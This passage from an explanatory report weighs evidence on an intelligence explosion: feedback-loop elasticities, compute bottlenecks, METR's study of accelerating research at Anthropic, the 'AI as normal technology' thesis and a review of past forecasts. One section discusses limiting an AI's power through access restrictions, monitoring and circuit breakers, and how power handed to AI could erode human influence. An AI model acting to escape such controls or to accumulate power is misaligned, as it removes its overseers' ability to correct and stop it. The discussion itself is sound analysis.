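Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that step 4 does not follow. Each new machine may be better at research, but it also faces a harder problem because its predecessors have already found the easier ideas.

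Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last. If each new generation takes three times as much work to design as the one before, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down even though machines do all the research. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, each wait will be three-quarters as long as the one before. Waits of 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on add up to four years, so in theory an infinite number of generations would arrive within that time.

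Good's argument therefore needs another premise, that each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. This is far from obvious. The economist Nicholas Bloom and others found that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### The condition for an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues turn the missing premise into a condition that researchers could measure. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for models at the level of GPT-2. $\dot A$ is the speed at which $A$ rises. The total elasticity $\mathcal{E}$ is the percentage by which $\dot A$ increases when $A$ increases by 1%, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed. If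 $\mathcal{E}$ is constant, then

$$\dot A=kA^{\mathcal{E}},\qquad\text{so the growth rate is}\quad \frac{\dot A}{A}=kA^{\mathcal{E}-1}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The result depends on whether $\mathcal{E}$ is below, equal to or above 1:

| Total elasticity | Result | Example | Months for each successive doubling of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth slows (a fizzle) | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
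| Exactly 1 | Steady exponential growth | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Above 1 | Growth keeps accelerating | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

If AI research stops speeding itself up, AI will still improve, and the slowdown may come after a large jump. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated further.

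The total elasticity has two parts:

$$\mathcal{E}=\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second is the feedback loop through AI's capabilities, $C$, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements faster. Studies of past software progress put the direct effect below 1. If it were 0.4, for example, the feedback loop would have to add more than 0.6 to cause an explosion. The total elasticity could stay below 1 even if AI did all the research.

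The elasticity can also change, which would make an apparent explosion short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvement can at most double its speed.

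An explosion could also be uneven. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues think progress would probably accelerate first on tasks that a program can check. AI might then improve its own algorithms very quickly while getting better at most other jobs much more slowly.

### When computing holds research back

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of AI researchers soars while the number of chips stays about the same. The outcome then depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

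$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is research output, $K$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is research labour by people or AI, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose all three quantities equal 1 today. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves a maximum of

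$$F_{\max}=2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Unlimited labour can at most double research output if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and can raise it to at most 32 times today's level if $\sigma$ is 5/6 (about 0.83).

| Increase in research labour | Output if $\sigma=0.5$ | Output if $\sigma=5/6$ | Output if $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
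| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No cap |

Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. They find that implausible. But even capped progress can still bring enormous change. At ten times the normal output, a year would produce a decade's worth of research, although the difficulty of finding new ideas would also rise faster.

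To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by buying so much more computing that wages become a smaller share of their spending, computing and researchers are good substitutes. The data fitted this pattern, and the estimated $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

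But experiments also need more computing as models grow, because some ideas need testing at close to full size. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

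The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The weakest figure is for research computing, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates would not change, but they could if the ratio varied over time. In the version based on experiments, the assumption implies that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments each year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

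They also assume that AI would be no better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. If it were better, the same chips could test more ideas. AI's skill at choosing experiments is already improving quickly, and this could help researchers get more from the same chips as well as automate research.

### Ideas that work only at scale, and shortages of data

Even with enough computing for experiments, AI researchers might lack the computing to use their discoveries. Hans Gundlach and others found in 2025 that pre-training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In an extreme version of this pattern,

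$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $T$ is training computing. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capabilities, but raising it further has no effect until developers get more chips.

Past progress may make the bottleneck look worse than it is. Developers expected to have more computing each year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work best in small training runs. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, so this objection weakens the case for a bottleneck but doesn't refute it.

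Data could run short too. Forethought thinks this would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, because AI could design a learning algorithm that needs less data. But AI would first have to become superintelligent at AI research with the data it already has.

Whether that happens depends partly on what kind of data progress requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-off gain, but AI could build new tasks for reinforcement learning and keep improving them. This works best for tasks that a program can check, so a shortage of data is more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to certain abilities than to prevent one.

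### Two abilities that must improve together

One objection to simple models of an intelligence explosion is that they treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this assumption implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

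Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI eventually does its own tasks very fast while everyone waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both

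$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1}_{\text{efficiency}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1}_{\text{capability}}$$

When the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by $\mu$%. The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In this model, $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it to 0.61. At that value, automating half of the tasks could raise research output to at most six times what people produce alone, and automating 90% could raise it to about 370 times with enough AI labour.

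Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency ratio at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases where efficiency grew most slowly, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

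The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, which could stop an explosion even when both ratios exceed 1, so the 49% figure is not a forecast. The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, which may overstate what AI can do on messier research. But with a ratio of 3.45, AI's capability could grow considerably more slowly than Tadepalli estimates before it became the main obstacle, so efficiency is more important to measure.

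### Nine per cent against a threshold of fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues applied their condition to recent progress. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Historically, multiplying the computing used to train a model by 2.7 has raised its score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Raising the score by one point therefore takes roughly a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

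Efficiency and research effort, which includes both labour and computing, each grew about threefold a year, so a 15% gain in efficiency has taken about 15% more research effort. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 15%.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

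Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Research also speeds up less than staff do, because experiments still need computing power. If labour and computing matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output, or 4.4% per point.

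The threshold is just as uncertain. It relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is that it grows tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would be 24%. An estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% is therefore only weak evidence that an explosion isn't already under way. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the return from each point is probably rising.

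They also cite a METR experiment that found sharply diminishing returns when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct study of whether AI research is speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

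METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more to the tests.

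The acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

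Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks, the parts that matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

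The share due to AI is already in dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

If labour and research computing both rose fourfold, labour would multiply the pace of progress by 2.1 and computing by 1.9. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training computing does not refute this, because companies can run many more experiments without expanding their final training runs any faster. The distinction between labour and computing matters because, in an intelligence explosion, AI labour would have to sustain the acceleration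 without extra chips.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, and two months later METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Both findings can be right, because a tool that makes researchers more productive speeds up progress whether or not each gain is enough to produce another of the same size. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, whereas the condition for an explosion assumes that both stay fixed. If the total elasticity were 0.8, for example, AI could still double the pace of research for a while, but progress would then slow unless the company kept adding resources.

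The findings also cover different periods. The 9% estimate relies on what Anthropic's staff said in April 2026. By November they were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, arrives at a similar figure from METR's results:

1. Better algorithms and more training computing both improve models. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it had to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
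2. If labour and computing matter equally to research, labour must have increased by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace may now take about ten times as much labour.

Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain triples effective labour. If labour and computing still matter equally, research output rises by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 times. That would exceed the threshold of 15% per index point only if the models had improved by less than four points. If labour were the only input that mattered, the limit would be about eight points. Both calculations rely on staff's own estimates of their productivity, so they suggest how close the loop could be to sustaining itself but can't establish whether it does.

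Davidson concludes that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence of an explosion afterwards. He thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents extra labour from helping. The production function supports this if Cotra's figures are right and the extra labour was the main cause. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, research output could never more than double, and ten times the labour would raise it only 1.8 times, less than Cotra's estimate of two to three times.

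We can't tell from the same figures whether computing will become a bottleneck later. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.8 if $\sigma$ is 5/6 and by 3.2 if it is 1, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish between the two. A million times the labour would multiply output by 24 and 1,000 respectively. A company could therefore see AI research accelerate as believers in an explosion expect, and run into a severe computing bottleneck only after automating far more of the work.

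### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct test would be to keep a research team's staff and chips constant while giving it each new model as it became available. If each round of improvements took longer than the last, progress would be slowing down. Constant intervals would indicate steady growth, and shrinking intervals would indicate that the feedback loop was sustaining itself. The team would have to work on the whole training process, because easy gains in one part could look like runaway growth for a few months. Some improvements would also need testing in full-size training runs, because they might not carry over from smaller ones.

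Companies could estimate the bottleneck separately by randomly assigning some teams more AI labour and others more computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, the two inputs would be poor substitutes. Managers' guesses are much weaker evidence than an experiment, but they would be easy to collect from several companies.

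The threshold would become much clearer if developers published how much computing they used to train each model. Outside estimates have been poor since 2024, which is why they disagree so much about algorithmic efficiency. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the growth rate of efficiency would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning everything else in the model would resolve 24%. Researchers would also need figures for models of several sizes to tell which gains depend on scale.

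Anthropic has begun to publish relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The data on computing power could help test Tadepalli's explanation of the recent acceleration. The share of research done by AI could reach 100% in a fizzle, in steady growth or in an explosion, so it is less informative than it may seem.

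## Slow adoption: the view of AI as normal technology

Even if AI research speeds itself up, firms, hospitals and courts will still have to work out how to use the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this will take decades. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

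Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it.

### From invention to reorganised work

The argument runs:

1. AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
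2. Between a new method and a large effect, someone has to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work.
3. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model removes few of them.
4. Developers need lessons from real use to improve their products, so slow adoption also slows development.
5. So AI's large effects will take decades.

The stages come from diffusion theory, the study of how innovations spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage an example and a way to measure it:

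| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Reorganisation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws, norms |

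A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

*Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, illustrates premise 4 by comparing two AI systems. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play chess better than any person ever had, because it could play against itself and see who won. Waymo's driverless cars took about twenty years to develop, because their designers had to test them on real streets. The designers learned only from those tests, for example, that cars waiting together in a parking lot would honk at one another through the night.

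Factory electrification is the standard example of reorganisation. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. When electric motors became available in the 1880s, many owners put a large motor where the engine had been and changed nothing else, and they gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories saw most of the benefit only in the 1920s.

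Steam power was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that they came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. One reason was that steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. This applies less to AI, because office work is already a large part of the economy.

AI can also fail between the first stage and the second. Epic, whose medical record software serves 54% of American patients, sells a tool that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung institute, reports that the tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts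 involved sepsis (about 840 of 6,900).

Epic had defined sepsis partly by how doctors treated it, whereas the researchers used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The tool may mainly have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

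The case shows that a product can do well in its developer's tests and still be nearly useless. But it is a poor example of slow adoption, because many hospitals were using the tool before outsiders found these problems.

### Intelligence and power

People who expect faster change often reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find ways around such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the outcome depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but control far more of the world because they have better technology and institutions. Likewise, a brilliant AI can do only what its access to money, machines and people allows. Its owners can restrict that access, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it if it exceeds set limits.

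They also think intelligence often brings little advantage, because many outcomes depend on chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique, says these predictions have already proved false or soon will. It adds that human performance can level off well below what is possible. For example, methods for predicting the shapes of proteins were stuck at about 40% accuracy until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

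Dwarkesh Patel supports the distinction between intelligence and power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, arguing that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, not because they are the best strategists. According to the critique, however, powerful people hire physicists, so intelligence is still necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient.

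Patel is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but people may still choose to give AI power. A company that wants an AI to negotiate with suppliers has a reason to let it sign contracts, and many such decisions could gradually reduce human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI's power depends partly on human choices, writing that many limits on it "are (and should be) external" to the system.

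### What changed in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. They also thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, though they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

By July 2026 that footnote had become an explicit exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture at a leading AI conference, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In November he and Kapoor founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities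 to keep improving quickly, but AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

This is a real concession, because the framework covered self-improvement in 2025 and might no longer apply to it in 2026. It also makes the framework harder to refute, since its defenders could treat an intelligence explosion as the exception. But Narayanan still makes a substantive claim about self-improvement, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

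Kapoor and colleagues still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, partly because expert reviewers rejected the AI-written papers in their group's tests. They now put more emphasis on changing institutions, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, for example by resisting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

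The 2025 guide calls the thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim. That is fair if the thesis is only that AI must pass through several stages before it changes society. The claim that this will take decades is stronger, since someone could accept all the stages and expect them to take five years.

### Use, profit and productivity

So far, AI has spread faster than it has changed the economy. A quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Bureau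 of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year before, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The profit figure is the least informative of these. It doesn't show how large the effects were, and competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, in which case AI could raise productivity without raising profits.

The productivity figure can't reveal a modest benefit either. The 2025 essay cites a study which found that, in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. If Gallup's daily users now use AI for a quarter of their working hours, with the same benefit, then counting only those users,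 AI would assist 4% of all work hours and raise national productivity by 1%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.25 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

We can still rule out a very large effect so far. If AI had doubled what those daily users produce, and they were otherwise average workers, national output per hour would have risen by about 16%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect no very large effect yet, but so would someone who thinks the economy will change suddenly once AI can do whole jobs. Computers also seemed to do little for productivity in the 1980s, before American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s.

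Programming is more revealing, because AI is already very good at it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work of releasing software. If AI makes a share $f$ of a job $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls from $T$ to

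$$T'=T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right)$$

An increase of 180% makes $s=2.8$. If releases rise by 30% because each takes $1/1.3$ of the time, $f$ is about 0.36. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting approval. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is rough because it treats the largest measured increase in coding as typical, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. AI could also learn to do more of the remaining work, which would increase $f$.

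### How much faster AI could make a new drug

Clinical trials are a harder obstacle, because researchers have to wait to see what a drug does to people. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times for each stage of developing a drug, in *How to improve R&D productivity*. Suppose AI makes the first three stages ten times as fast and changes nothing else:

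| Stage | Typical years | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the disease target | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Picking out the most promising compounds | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Refining them into a drug candidate | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial, for early signs of benefit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial, to confirm the benefit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
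| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **9.45** |

The total falls by only 30%. If the first three stages took no time at all, development would still take nine years, so a drug that an AI started on today would reach patients around the end of 2035.

AI could still help a great deal without shortening any trial, by choosing better drug candidates. Paul and colleagues estimated that 54% of drugs pass phase 1, 34% of those pass phase 2, and 70% of those pass phase 3, so about 13% of drugs that enter trials pass all three. If AI chose candidates that were twice as likely to pass phase 2, about 26% would pass all three.

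The trials can also change. Kapoor and colleagues treat the bottleneck as the start of the analysis, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. If trials took half as long, the total in the table would fall from 9.45 years to 6.2, which would save almost as much time as making the first three stages ten times as fast.

Covid-19 vaccines show how much institutions can speed up in an emergency. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of the time in between went on testing and manufacturing. Companies overlapped stages that they normally do in sequence, governments paid for production in advance, and the virus was so common that trials gave quick results. Most drugs can't be tested that quickly. For example, a treatment that slows Alzheimer's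 disease may take years to show a benefit, however efficient the regulator is.

### Whether AI will spread faster than past technologies

*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a workplace, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent could read a company's manuals, write the software that connects its systems, and teach the staff to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what organisations know is not written down, and that the bottlenecks are often regulations or disagreements that better technology can't resolve. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous costs of not modernising. This argument is stronger for air traffic control than for an ordinary office, where connecting two databases is just a programming task. If AI could also learn on the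 job, it could pick up unwritten knowledge as new employees do. Most of the remaining obstacles would then be permissions that somebody has to give.

Competition could also speed up adoption, because companies that adopt AI quickly might drive out those that don't. How long this takes depends on how big their advantage is. If a start-up has 1% of a market and its sales grow 30% a year relative to its rivals', it will reach half the market in about 18 years. If its relative sales double every year, it will take less than seven. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and unreliable products to hold back reckless adopters. They also note that in fields such as law, both sides can use AI to produce more arguments, which may do little for anyone else.

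More than a billion people already use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access alone is not diffusion, which depends on how much people use a technology and what for. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. GPT-5 then greatly increased their use by switching to them automatically, so a product change quickly removed a barrier that might have looked like slow human learning. The critique adds that AI is more like social media and smartphones, which took off within years, than personal computers. The guide concedes that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

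### Dangerous uses

These delays would do little to stop a criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agree that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument that society can become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

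The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are different in kind. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He thinks such dangers could justify restricting which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain at most a few months, because freely downloadable models are only that far behind the leading ones.

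They would rather strengthen the targets. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies tested software better, fixed flaws faster and rewarded people who reported them, instead of restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

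These measures seem worthwhile, but they depend on institutions that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to change slowly. They say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they acknowledge that the American government is bad at the coordination these measures require. If hospitals need decades to reorganise around AI, they seem unlikely to strengthen their defences in the few months before a dangerous capability becomes freely available.

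## How past forecasts by doubters and believers have fared

Both doubters and believers have made predictions with dates attached, and some of those dates have passed. Doubters have often been wrong about which tasks AI would fail at, and company leaders about how soon AI would match people overall.

### Predictions that have come due

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would fail, because no text explains something so obvious. By 2023 ordinary chatbots could answer such questions.

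Gary Marcus has a mixed record. On January 1, 2025, he correctly predicted that nobody would achieve AGI that year. GPT-5, released that August, scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test. But in July 2025, when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast great progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw that progress coming (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

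In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Todd, who expected fast progress, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Company leaders made the opposite mistake. Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) judged that none of this had happened. Amodei may have come closest. According to *What the hell happened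 with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), Anthropic reported by July 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its code, though a company that makes coding agents is hardly typical.

Anthropic also has an official forecast, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines. In March 2025 the company expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. AI arguably meets that standard in mathematics. The public evidence is much weaker in other fields, but the deadline has not quite passed.

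*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. It also underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

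| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | Wrong |
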